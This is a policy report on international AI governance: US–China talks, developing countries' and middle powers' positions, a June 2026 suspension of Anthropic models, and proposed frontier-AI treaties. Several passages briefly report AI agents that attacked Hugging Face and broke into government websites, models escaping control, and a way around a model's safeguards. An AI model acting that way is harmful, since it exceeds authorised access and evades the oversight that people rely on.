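|---|---|---|
| 14 May 2024, Geneva | Officials discussed AI risks | Attending |
| 16 November 2024, Lima | Presidents affirmed human control over nuclear use | Endorsing a text |
| 20 September 2026, New York | Economic officials discussed AI during trade talks | Attending |
| September 2026, Washington | Presidents agreed to create a dialogue and an incident channel | Endorsing a text; reporting duties undefined |
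| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Presidents discussed human control; Bessent reported a military understanding | Attending, and perhaps an unwritten undertaking |

The United States and China have both accepted talks and, in principle, that they should tell each other about serious incidents. Neither has publicly told the other that it will limit its training of frontier models, the number of chips it owns or the capabilities of the systems it releases, and they have not agreed to any inspections.

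The Lima statement and Bessent's account of Shenzhen come closest to limits, but both concern how armed forces use AI. A country could follow both fully and still build any AI system it liked. An exchange of testing methods would not be an inspection, because each side would choose what to show and neither would examine the other's models.

Notification does not fit neatly into the four levels. It is less demanding than a cap because it restricts no technology, but a real duty to report would require a government to reveal failures it might rather hide. For now, the United States and China have promised only to build a channel, and either could keep that promise without reporting anything.

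### The American case against global rules

Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen that the United States was proud to lead the world in AI and would not let anyone control or stifle it. He opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Interfax-Ukraine reports that he called AI the largest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and said he did not want to destroy its potential. He also said some bad elements of AI needed careful management, which leaves room for the United States to write its own rules.

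On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". He called a fixation on "so-called existential risk" a danger to progress. Five months later he led the American delegation that repeated this rejection in New Delhi.

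The administration argues that rules that slow AI down would reduce economic growth. Its political concern is that international bodies might bind the United States to rules Americans had not chosen, since the country could lose a vote in a body with 193 members.

This helps explain how the same president could reject global regulation and set up a dialogue with China within two months. In a bilateral negotiation, the United States can refuse anything it dislikes. The administration also does not reject all international verification. The day before Kratsios spoke, Trump told the General Assembly that he would lead an effort to use AI to verify the ban on biological weapons, though he did not propose letting anyone verify AI itself.

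Bessent told CNBC that the American lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that people are using in cyberattacks. The lead may protect against Chinese models, but it does not protect anyone from accidents with American ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were built with models from a leading American company. If the leading country faces new dangers first, as seems likely, staying ahead may make such accidents more frequent.

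Trump's confidence that the United States is ahead in AI seems to make it easier to agree to talks but harder to agree to limits. Chan told The Straits Times that this belief gives Trump more leeway to approve discussions, but that an arms control treaty for AI is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Both points are consistent with the earlier model of a leading state that expects to extend its lead, since such a state loses little by talking. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he also said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

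Other Americans disagree with him. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called in November for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that California could try cooperating with China while the federal government moves slowly. The Republicans lost ground in the November midterm elections, so critics of the president's AI policy may have more influence from January. Congress could require companies to report incidents, which would provide information to share through the channel, but it cannot negotiate a limit with China on the president's behalf.

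### What China says about slowing down

Chinese officials talk about AI safety more readily than Trump does, but they do not usually present it as a reason to slow AI development. Vice-premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that nobody can accelerate with confidence without control of the brakes. In this view, safety makes fast development possible. Xi's appeal in Shenzhen similarly asked for coordination and human control but not for a pause. After the September summit, China described dialogue with the United States as an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

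China states its objections to restrictions most clearly in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which claims an equal right for all countries to develop and use AI. The initiative opposes technological monopolies, exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and unilateral measures that disrupt supply chains. China is plainly referring to American export controls on advanced chips. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang again complained of a shortage of chips and warned that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies.

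A country that says this would probably object to an agreement that locked in its present disadvantage. This is an inference, and the evidence for it is weaker than in the nuclear case, where China has refused proposals for decades and given its reasons. Neither government appears to have proposed a limit on frontier AI to the other, so there is no refusal to examine. China also does not seem to have set a public condition for accepting one, like its demand that the largest nuclear powers cut their arsenals first.

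US chip controls have not kept China from talking. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad, but Xi still met Trump. In 2024, by contrast, China suspended its consultations on nuclear arms control, citing American arms sales to Taiwan. This suggests that China is currently more willing to join talks on AI than on nuclear arms control, although the whole relationship was friendlier in 2026, and Taiwan matters more to Beijing than chips do.

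If China accepted a cap on its AI development while the United States still controlled the supply of the best chips, it would face two restrictions, one of which Washington could tighten at will. Beijing would therefore have good reason to ask for looser chip controls in return, which Washington would have good reason to refuse as long as it regards those controls as the basis of its lead.

Some leading Chinese scientists have supported limits on AI development. In March 2024, researchers including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin met Western colleagues in Beijing and agreed on a set of red lines, one of which was that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. They had chosen to attend a meeting on AI safety, so they do not represent Chinese experts in general, let alone the government. But their agreement shows that a scientist in China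 can publicly support such limits.

The recent expert evidence on Chinese motives is less direct. All the specialists VOA interviewed about the dialogue work for American organisations. Yuyuan Tantian spoke to people on both sides, but it has a reason to make China look cooperative and does not name the Chinese negotiator it quotes.

### Is China close enough to expect to catch up?

In a panel discussion reported by VOA, Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, said the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. He said the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

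The size of the gap between American and Chinese models depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Every model at the frontier in that time was American. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used a website where people compare answers from two models without knowing which is which. The best American model led the best Chinese one by about 9% in January 2024 and by less than 2% in February 2025. Both comparisons predate most of the models released in 2026.

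The UN scientific panel's estimate of July 2026 implies an American lead of about five to one in computing power in the largest supercomputers. The gap in chips may be wider. Bessent said that Chinese companies were probably many years behind, and that they had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced they can buy under licence, because they were trying to build their own chip industry. He has an interest in making the export controls look effective. If Chinese buyers are really turning down better foreign chips, China may be fairly confident that its own will catch up, or may just want to stop depending on an American licence.

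These figures support McGuire's first claim, that the United States is ahead, more clearly than his second. China could stay seven months behind for ten years, because American companies keep improving their models. Whether China should expect to catch up depends on whether the lag is shrinking, and the two measures of models give different impressions. The Stanford figures show the gap closing rapidly, but voters may not notice differences on hard tasks. Epoch's range shows no obvious end to the American lead. None of these numbers can establish what Chinese leaders believe, but a gap of a few months in models at least makes it reasonable for them to expect to catch up.

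The different gaps also mean that different limits would favour different sides. A freeze on each country's stock of chips would fix the present ratio at about five to one, and China would have the same reason to refuse it as any weaker state that expects to grow. A common ceiling on how capable a model may be would work the other way. If nobody could go beyond today's best systems and Chinese developers kept up their pace, they would reach the ceiling in about seven months and the American lead in models would disappear. (It might take longer, since followers learn from what leaders publish and release.)

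Fear of lock-in should make China oppose a cap on chips much more than a common ceiling on models. The wish to keep its lead should make the United States oppose the ceiling. If China refused even a common ceiling, that would suggest that concern about inspections, or a general dislike of limits, mattered more than lock-in.

### Did the incidents of 2026 make either side more willing?

The attack on Hugging Face was the most alarming of several incidents. OpenAI's agents also broke into an Australian government data portal and several American government websites, and Veja mentions similar reports about other laboratories. Some evidence is consistent with the idea that these events led Trump and Xi to agree to talks. Bessent named out-of-control agents as a subject for the dialogue, and Yuyuan Tantian wrote about models that escape control. The governments also agreed on a channel for incidents,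 which the 2024 talks had not produced.

But both governments were willing to talk about AI in 2024, long before these incidents. At most, the incidents may have led them to accept notification. Trump remained unwilling to accept new guardrails, and neither government has offered a limit.

The AI agreement was also part of a much larger package. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) lists it alongside faster work on military crisis communications and continued cooperation through the Board of Trade, which deals with tariffs. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), the two militaries discussed crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and maritime safety in Shanghai in the week of the Shenzhen summit. None of these other measures required a rogue AI agent to prompt them. Presidents who meet four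 times in a year need agreements to announce, and it is easy to agree on a channel without defining it.

Officials in the farm working group held a publicly announced meeting in November and the AI officials apparently did not, even though agriculture had no emergency comparable to the attack on Hugging Face. If fear of AI accidents were driving the talks, one would expect more urgency on AI than on farm trade. The comparison is imperfect, because farm trade is an old subject with officials ready to discuss it, and AI incidents involve secrets.

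The dates of the first drafts would be better evidence. If officials proposed an incident channel before the May summit, the July attack cannot have prompted the idea, though it may have helped to get the proposal accepted. If the idea first appears in papers from August, the case that the incidents prompted it would be much stronger. Neither government is likely to publish such papers soon, but former officials often describe negotiations after leaving office.

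The governments' next steps may be more revealing. Ordinary summit diplomacy can produce a hotline without competent staff at either end. Governments that were really worried would appoint technical staff, agree on a definition of an incident and make their companies report incidents, all of which take effort and bring little publicity. An early sign would be whether one government calls the other after the next serious incident, and whether the call provides information that the receiving government could not have read in the news.

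The trade truce between the two countries, which runs until 10 January 2027, offers another test of why they hold AI talks. If the truce collapses and the AI talks stop too, the talks were probably a by-product of the economic negotiations where they have taken place. If officials keep meeting about AI while tariffs rise, at least one side must value the talks for their own sake.

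## What states without frontier AI say about taking part

Most governments have no frontier AI to limit, so they cannot bargain over limits as the United States and China can. They join international talks mainly to ask for a say in the rules, or for help in using and checking systems that other countries build. Governments that stay away rarely say why. About 30 UN members missed the Global Dialogue in July 2026, and none appears to have explained its absence, so the available statements come mostly from governments that wanted to take part.

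Some governments are not invited to talks on AI, some have no experts to send, and others distrust the rules that might result. These obstacles need different remedies, because an invitation doesn't help a ministry without experts and paying for travel doesn't reduce a government's distrust of the rules.

### Not being invited

Omar Hilale, Morocco's ambassador to the UN, complained about exclusion at a meeting in New York shortly before the Dialogue. According to iAfrica, he cited the UN panel's count of 118 countries that were in none of the seven initiatives it examined, and warned that if the Geneva meeting failed, "exclusive clubs" would go on writing the rules. He was speaking only for Morocco, which is well connected. It led the first General Assembly resolution on AI with the United States in 2024, and the two countries' ambassadors jointly chair a group of more than 60 member states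 interested in AI.

The drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention is a more specific example of exclusion. None of the 11 non-member states that negotiated the text was from Africa, South Asia or Southeast Asia, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). Cameroon and Ghana joined the drafting committee as observers in 2025, after the convention had opened for signature.

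Of the five Latin American states that helped negotiate the convention, only Uruguay has signed it.

African governments were much keener on a text from their own continent. At a summit in Rwanda in April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence. Okolo and Raji argue that including countries should mean involving them in starting an agreement, not just asking them to sign a finished one. This pattern fits their view, although the declaration also came with a proposed $60 billion fund, which would have been attractive whoever wrote the text.

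### Too few experts and too many meetings

The South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, sees the number of forums itself as a problem. In a May 2026 policy brief, it argues that talks with overlapping agendas and competing approaches have sometimes pushed developing countries' priorities aside (South Centre, *Leading Global Artificial Intelligence Governance from Outcomes to Impact*). In July 2026 alone, governments could attend the Dialogue in Geneva on the 6th and 7th, a treaty signing in Shanghai on the 16th and a large AI conference there the next day. A ministry with only two officials who understood AI would have had to choose between these events or send someone who didn't understand AI.

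It is hard to say how many governments have this problem. Delegation sizes would be the best measure, but the UN's total of more than 3,000 participants in Geneva is not broken down by country. A General Assembly vote in February 2026 offers a weak clue. Members approved the 40 experts on the UN's scientific panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, so 72 of the 193 members did not vote. Some may have had nobody following the subject, others may not have cared about the outcome, and a few may have lost their vote because they owed the UN money.

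There is also little public evidence on travel funding. In a blog post, Santosh Sidgel, who runs Digital Rights Nepal, describes a visit to Geneva supported by MAP-AI, a project that helps people outside government take part in AI talks (Sidgel (2026), in *Can the majority world keep up in the AI race?*). His case shows that a campaigner from a poor country may need a grant to attend, but not whether Nepal's government could pay for its own officials.

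The lack of expertise is easier to document. Okolo and Raji counted about 13 African countries with an AI strategy or a draft policy by July 2025. Fiji plans to write its national AI framework by 2027. Delegates from a country without a policy can still speak, but they have no agreed national position to defend when someone proposes a definition or a testing standard. Nepal has a policy, but its AI sector scored 0.68 out of 100 for maturity in an index that Sidgel cites.

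### Distrust of rules that could restrict later development

In Geneva, the South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) called for "interoperability, not uniformity", meaning national rules that work together without being identical. It also called for room to try local approaches, and for developing countries to control how others use their national data to train AI and to avoid dependence on any single supplier's technology.

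These requests are much milder than India's objection to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would have made India's lower status permanent. The South Centre did not mention a cap on training frontier models, and Hilale does not seem to have either, so it is unclear how many developing countries would oppose one. A high enough cap would not restrict a country that trains only small models. A government with larger ambitions could still see the cap as making its lower status permanent, and one that relies on cheap foreign models might worry that the cap would slow their improvement.

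Many of these governments may be more uninterested in frontier AI talks than suspicious of them. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy highlights four kinds of risk, according to Okolo and Raji: environmental damage, failures such as biased systems and misused data, wider harms such as unemployment, and threats to African values. Losing control of an advanced system is not one of the four. A government with these priorities could reasonably send its few experts to a meeting on jobs or data rather than one on frontier AI.

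### What governments and advocates wanted from the Dialogue

Hilale, speaking for Morocco, called for an AI framework that all countries, including those in Africa, would help to develop. The South Centre also wanted funding, including a Global Fund on AI, for which the UN secretary-general has proposed $3 billion. Costa Rica suggested that countries aim for "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests that this could start with shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Morocco and Costa Rica were stating government positions, but the South Centre's statement does not commit the member states it works for.

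Campaigners used the word "inclusion" differently. CADE's *Civil society groups call for more inclusive approach to global AI governance* summarises a joint report on the Dialogue by several civil society coalitions. The coalitions agreed that gaps in capacity between countries needed more attention, but objected that the meeting had left out many women and Indigenous people and had given outsiders few chances to talk to governments directly. A state can win an equal voice at the UN without its critics getting one, and ambassadors have little reason to raise this.

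Sidgel found significant participation from the Global Majority in Geneva but thought the realities of developing countries got less attention. He wants their governments to agree on common positions before the second session in May 2027. These would be most useful with a text to negotiate, but the first session produced only the co-chairs' summary.

Developing countries may find it hard to agree with one another. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, divide them into four types. Most African Union members put development first, and Southeast Asian states balance competing sets of rules. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want technological and regulatory autonomy, while Pacific and Caribbean islands rely on frameworks from regional and international bodies. Cai and Guan therefore doubt that the Global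 South will soon act as a bloc and expect looser cooperation on subjects such as affordable computing power.

### A seat, a skill or a small group

The South Centre says talks on AI governance are legitimate only if developing countries can take part substantively and have an equal voice. The best argument for this is that people everywhere bear the risks of AI, including people whose governments had no part in building it. States also have little reason to respect rules that others wrote for them, and some that are weak today may be able to build dangerous systems later.

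An equal voice gives a state little influence in a forum that the strongest states can ignore. Chatham House supports the UN process but accepts that the process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. A formal right to speak also doesn't help a delegate who cannot follow a technical dispute. The South Centre partly agrees, since it also asked for help with testing and verifying AI systems.

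Cai and Guan treat capability as the main measure of inclusion. They write that it is "not difficult" to get developing countries onto a list of signatories. In their view, a country is included when it can evaluate models, regulate what its public bodies buy, build its own datasets and get access to computing power. Suppose a health ministry is offered an AI system for diagnosing patients. Staff who can test the system in local languages can reject a bad one, whether or not the country has signed a declaration on safe AI. Signing one would not protect patients if the staff could not run those tests.

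Cai and Guan support their case with figures on unequal capacity. By one count, Africa has about 260 data centres and the United States has 4,438. The same count puts China at only 369, fewer than Germany, so it is a poor guide to computing power, but few people would dispute that Africa's shortage is real.

Whoever supplies the chips and training for this capability gains influence, which a country with no say in the rules is badly placed to resist. Cai and Guan recommend contract terms that prevent dependence on one supplier, though a poor country may not be able to insist on them. Their argument also suits China, which that same month was offering practical help to recruit members for its new AI organisation, so it needs checking. It holds up fairly well, except that being able to test AI is not enough by itself. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every body set up to evaluate AI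 in the places they studied had no power to act on its findings.

Supporters of small groups care most about speed. Chatham House argues that groups of interested countries can pool computing power or agree on standards, such as ways to label AI-generated images, without waiting for everyone else. Countries that aren't rich can form such groups too. Brazil's national AI plan, for example, supports 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners.

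Hilale objects to clubs because latecomers have to accept the founders' rules. Chatham House acknowledges that several groups could also adopt incompatible standards. Small groups do not always reach agreement quickly, either. In June 2026 the seven G7 governments discussed access to American AI models at their summit in France, with the heads of the leading companies present, but reached no binding result.

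For most of the 118 countries, being able to test and refuse a product will probably matter more over the next few years than having a vote on frontier AI. But that ability would give them no reason to accept limits that others had designed, so it cannot replace a say in writing those limits.

### How a study chose twenty middle powers

Schwab and colleagues define AI middle powers as places that host no frontier developer but still influence how others use, buy or regulate AI. They count a place as hosting a frontier developer if any company headquartered there had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026, a threshold taken from Californian law. France and Canada are borderline cases, because Mistral and Cohere build general-purpose models that outside estimates put below the threshold. A single larger training run by either company could remove its country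 from the category.

The twenty in the sample are Australia, Brazil, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru, Singapore, South Africa, South Korea, Switzerland, Taiwan, the United Arab Emirates, Britain and the European Union. The researchers wanted to include every major region and chose places whose languages they could read. They then scored each one on six equally weighted measures, including economic weight, defence, and resources and computing infrastructure. Scores ranged from 3.42 for Kenya to 8.15 for France. The researchers used the scores to check that the sample covered a wide range, so a country's absence does not mean it scored too low. The Netherlands, for example, is covered only through the European Union.

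The study found many relevant provisions in the twenty middle powers it chose to examine, but only 22% were in binding law. Outside the European Union, no jurisdiction in the sample legally required developers to have their models evaluated. These findings may not hold for other middle powers, but they suggest that many governments that want a say over frontier AI have not yet used the powers they have at home.

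### What middle powers control

Dada's opinion article *How Europe must respond to America's AI warning shot* lists things the AI industry needs from middle powers. The table adds Taiwan's chip factories and a rough assessment, not Dada's, of how a government could use each asset in negotiations.

| Asset | Where | Use in negotiations |
|---|---|---|
| Machines for making chips | Netherlands, Japan | Strong: a government can refuse export licences |
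| Advanced chip manufacturing | Taiwan | Strong on paper, but Taiwan depends on American protection |
| High-bandwidth memory chips | South Korea | Strong, at a heavy cost to Korean exporters |
| Energy for data centres | Canada, France, Norway | Slow: it mostly affects new sites |
| A large market | European Union | Moderate: restrictions also hurt European users |
| Industrial data | Germany | Weak: companies hold most of it |
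| Researchers and AI security expertise | Britain | Weak: people can move |

Europe is much weaker in computing power, with 5% of the world's AI computing according to Dada. She warns that leverage from a single asset is fragile because new technology can make the asset redundant, and she wants middle powers to bargain together.

Market size may also bring less influence than it once did. Companies around the world changed how they handled personal data to meet European privacy law, partly because running two systems was expensive. With AI, a company can sell the same model everywhere and give extra documents only to European customers. Schwab and colleagues report this argument and the rebuttal that the safety measures in the European code for general-purpose AI apply to the model itself, which is costly to customise for each market.

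The analyst Anton Leicht thinks that middle powers gain little by trying to constrain frontier developers from outside and should concentrate on how people use AI. If he is right, middle powers have less reason to join talks on limiting frontier models. They would still have a strong interest in talks about who may use those models, as the events of June 2026 showed.

### The suspension of June 2026

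On 12 June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to suspend access to two leading American models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic then shut both models down for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its other models stayed available, and the order did not cover other companies, although some accounts make it sound broader.

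The government cited national security. Anthropic said the letter gave no details. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but disputed that this justified a recall. The US Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days (Cyber Security News, 2026).

Allied governments reacted quickly. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said nobody had done anything wrong, but that it would be wrong not to "build out and diversify" (Fortune (2026)). The French minister for Europe, Benjamin Haddad, said Europe could not remain an open market that depended on technology designed, financed and controlled elsewhere (Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*). Britain's AI minister also raised technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion investment in chips (am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest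 AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026)).

None of this is clearly a change of position. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that a European Commission spokesman called the episode "a further illustration" of why Europe needed more technological sovereignty. The Commission had already proposed laws to strengthen European cloud, AI and chip companies, and the suspension gave governments a vivid argument for plans they already had.

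At the G7 summit a few days later, European leaders focused on regaining access. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, said it was in both sides' interest for Europeans to use the best models, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, hoped for close coordination with Washington (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026). The leaders discussed a scheme to let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models. Emmanuel Macron argued that the United States would benefit too, because nobody would buy American AI that might be switched off at any moment (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*).

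*Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the heads of the two companies proposed an American-led alliance to set rules for AI, and that Canada supported the idea. Days earlier, Carney had warned against relying too heavily on certain models. He may see no contradiction, because building alternatives takes years and Canadian companies need good models now. European businesses seem to have made a similar calculation. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes a French researcher as saying that most still put adoption and performance ahead of sovereignty.

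The suspension could either encourage governments to take part or discourage them. Governments that fear another cut-off might want international rules that guarantee access, but those that hope to become trusted partners would have good reason not to endorse rules that Washington rejects. There is no good evidence yet of either effect, and the 18-day suspension may have been too short to produce one.

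### Do middle powers fear the blocs?

Chatham House says many countries face a difficult choice between company-controlled American systems and Chinese models that anyone can download. Governments themselves express worry about depending on foreign technology, which is different from worrying about being bound by an American or Chinese bloc. A country can depend on American models without joining any agreement, and Kazakhstan joined American-led and Chinese-led groupings within two months.

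Washington's closest allies did not sign China's treaty in July, even after losing access to American models. But some middle powers may fear the blocs more than they admit, because a government asking Washington for access has good reason not to complain publicly about American pressure.

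## Who would have to join the proposed frontier AI agreements

No government appears to have proposed a treaty that would limit frontier AI, so the existing designs come from researchers. These researchers disagree about which states must join at the start and what would lead the others to join.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, California, published the most detailed design, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). Scher and colleagues think superintelligence could cause human extinction, so their draft treaty of 15 articles would halt progress towards it, possibly for decades.

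In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would check how countries regulate their AI developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency checks civilian nuclear plants. Belfield also proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries that passed the agency's checks could import advanced chips.

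*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, an online summary by the plan's designers, describes a coalition that would start without the United States or China. Velasco and colleagues' two-track plan for the AI summits would create a forum for negotiation but set no limits itself.

| | Superintelligence agreement | Agency and chip agreement | Two-track summits | Middle-power coalition |
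|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins first | United States and China | Allies that already test AI together | 16 suggested core members | Any group with 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population |
| Who may join later | Every state, but there is no accession clause | States whose regulation the agency certifies | States that meet the criteria | Every state, including the two leaders |
| What joining gives | Supervised use and purchase of AI chips | Chip imports, shared research and benefits | A say over hosts, agenda and declarations | Trade with members, joint resistance to retaliation |
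| What hold-outs face | Chip embargo, sanctions, force as a last resort | No imports of advanced chips | At most a place in the second track | Export controls, rising to economic isolation |
| Inspection | Continuous, at all but the smallest chip clusters | Monitoring of regulation, later data centre audits | None | Similar to the superintelligence agreement |

### Who has to be in at the start

Scher and colleagues start with the United States and China because neither can achieve much alone. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both stopped, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years, so the rest of the world would have to follow. But the draft agreement has no accession clause and no threshold for entry into force, although members must register their chips within 120 days of it taking effect.

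This is a serious gap because the two leaders, the United States and China, do not control the supply of chips. A Taiwanese company makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, a Dutch company makes all of the machines that print them, and two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory. If the treaty took effect once both leaders had ratified it, other countries might go on buying from these suppliers. If the suppliers' home countries also had to ratify it first, each would have a veto, though the list of required states would still be much shorter than the test ban treaty's 44.

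Taiwan is the hardest case, since China would not accept it as a party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying a nuclear arrangement in which Taiwan admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the AI inspectors would answer to a council on which China has a veto, and Taiwan may well see that as a much larger concession than accepting nuclear inspections.

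Belfield expects the agency to grow out of the network of safety institutes and the AI summits, and the chip agreement to build on existing export controls. The exporters would have a lot of leverage because many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies, whereas each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But refusing chips would put the least pressure on China, the most important country outside the network, because it makes some of its own chips and has reportedly ordered few of the American ones it is allowed to buy.

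Velasco and colleagues propose a core group that includes China and leaves out many countries that attended the earlier summits. Their suggested list omits 13 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil, Israel, Kenya and Nigeria, and has no African or Latin American members. Core members would choose the summit hosts from among themselves and set the agenda on advanced AI.

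The middle-power coalition sets a numerical threshold instead of listing required members. Its terms bind members only once they together have a fifth of the world's GDP and a fifth of its people, so no state has to confront a superpower almost alone. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia have more than a quarter of the world's GDP but less than a tenth of its people. On rough current figures, the European Union and India alone would just pass both tests. Without India, the coalition would need several other populous countries, such as Indonesia, Nigeria and Pakistan. The population condition therefore gives the Global Majority more influence at the start than any of the other plans do.

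### Rules that later members did not write

A country that joined the superintelligence agreement after the United States and China would have very little control over it. Those two states form the Executive Council, which decides by consensus, and each can veto the actions of the treaty's technical body. They can add other states to the Council but do not have to. Ordinary members may suggest amendments, but the Council can ignore them. Under the treaty's amendment article, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees to it, so an ordinary member could be bound by a change it opposed and had no vote on. The commentary, however, describes revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties".

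The inspection rules would also be unequal. In any member country, a developer that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to show its code and data, then wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Inspecting a suspected secret site would require the Council's consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Other members would have to open the site within 24 hours and could object only to individual inspectors. The technical body would have to pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments.

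Scher and colleagues propose safeguards that address some of these concerns. Inspectors could not take data away, military and intelligence sites could have less intrusive checks, and each of the two leading countries would run its own verification, so neither would have to rely on the other's consent to a surprise visit. These safeguards would do little for a third country worried about what the two leading countries might learn. Scher and colleagues also defend the small Council, saying that it would be quicker and that it reflects where power lies.

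Leaving would be harder than joining. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and first surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The draft defines advanced chips broadly enough to include many of those in ordinary phones. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions go beyond the precedents they found, but intend them to make it less likely that the remaining members will have to use force against a state that leaves. The conditions would also give a government that already fears entanglement good reason not to join.

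The same fear could affect much smaller steps. In an appendix, Scher and colleagues describe a hypothetical path that starts with a joint declaration, continues with secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs, and adds limits and inspections only later. This order makes sense as a way to build trust, but an official who opposes limits could cite it as proof that a hotline is the first step toward them.

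Earlier evidence is mixed on whether later members would accept all this. In experiments by Dannenberg and colleagues, relaxed terms did not attract more players, but letting members help set the terms did. India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it fixed an unequal status among states. Yet that treaty now has 191 parties, which shows that almost every state can end up accepting rules that favour a few. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons. A similar result might count as a success for many treaties, but not for the proposed AI treaty, because Scher and colleagues think a single superintelligence built outside it would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

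They expect other states to join once they understand the danger, with access to AI infrastructure as an incentive and sanctions for the reluctant. Governments that are frightened enough might accept a junior role. Velasco and colleagues defend their own core group more mildly, arguing that poorer countries already take part in other AI forums and that periodic reviews of the criteria would give excluded countries a chance to join. They concede that the group would look exclusive.

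Under the middle-power plan, countries like India and Brazil could write the rules instead, and the United States and China would be the latecomers. The Trump administration "totally" rejects global governance of AI, so it seems unlikely to be more willing than a smaller country to accept a text written by others.

### Pressure on hold-outs

Under the superintelligence agreement, members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the equipment to make them. Sanctions and visa bans could follow. As a last resort, the draft allows any member to sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware of a state that is trying to build superintelligence, and the Council reviews the action afterwards.

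MIRI responds to the worry about hold-outs by arguing that the agreement can work without worldwide adoption, provided that its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud computing. This is plausible for most countries, which could not replace the supply chain for many years, but it makes the agreement heavily dependent on the suppliers. MIRI's *Summary* also presents the agreement partly as a way to avoid war, arguing that states that understood the danger might otherwise attack each other's AI projects. But only members promise not to retaliate against a justified strike, so a hold-out with nuclear weapons would have made no such promise.

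The middle-power coalition would rely on trade. Its members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to outsiders and would restrict AI services from outsiders. If an outsider crossed agreed red lines in automating AI research, all members would respond jointly, first with stricter export controls, then with targeted sanctions and embargoes, and finally with complete economic isolation. They would also recognise a right to act in self-defence in extreme cases. The designers hope that a growing coalition would eventually persuade the two leaders not to race, because either could isolate the other by joining. The first leader to join would have to stop its work while its rival carried on, at least until the sanctions took effect.

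Washington unintentionally tested whether middle powers would bear such costs in June 2026, when it cut foreigners off from two of Anthropic's models. Allied leaders asked for access back, and most European businesses continued to put performance ahead of sovereignty. The coalition would ask the same countries to give up American AI services voluntarily, and perhaps to face American tariffs as well. Washington could also offer individual members better terms if they left. Heavy penalties for defectors might prevent that, but would make governments more reluctant to join. Barrett's warning that strong trade restrictions may lack credibility seems to apply here.

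The middle-power plan depends on timing, as its designers acknowledge, because a superpower may accept even full isolation for a chance at total victory once it believes that superintelligence is within reach.

### What South Korea and Kenya would be asked to do

South Korea produces much of the memory used in AI chips but has no frontier developer by Schwab and colleagues' definition. Kenya has neither a frontier developer nor factories for advanced chips. The table shows what each plan would mean for both countries.

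| Plan | South Korea would get | South Korea would have to | Kenya would get | Kenya would have to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
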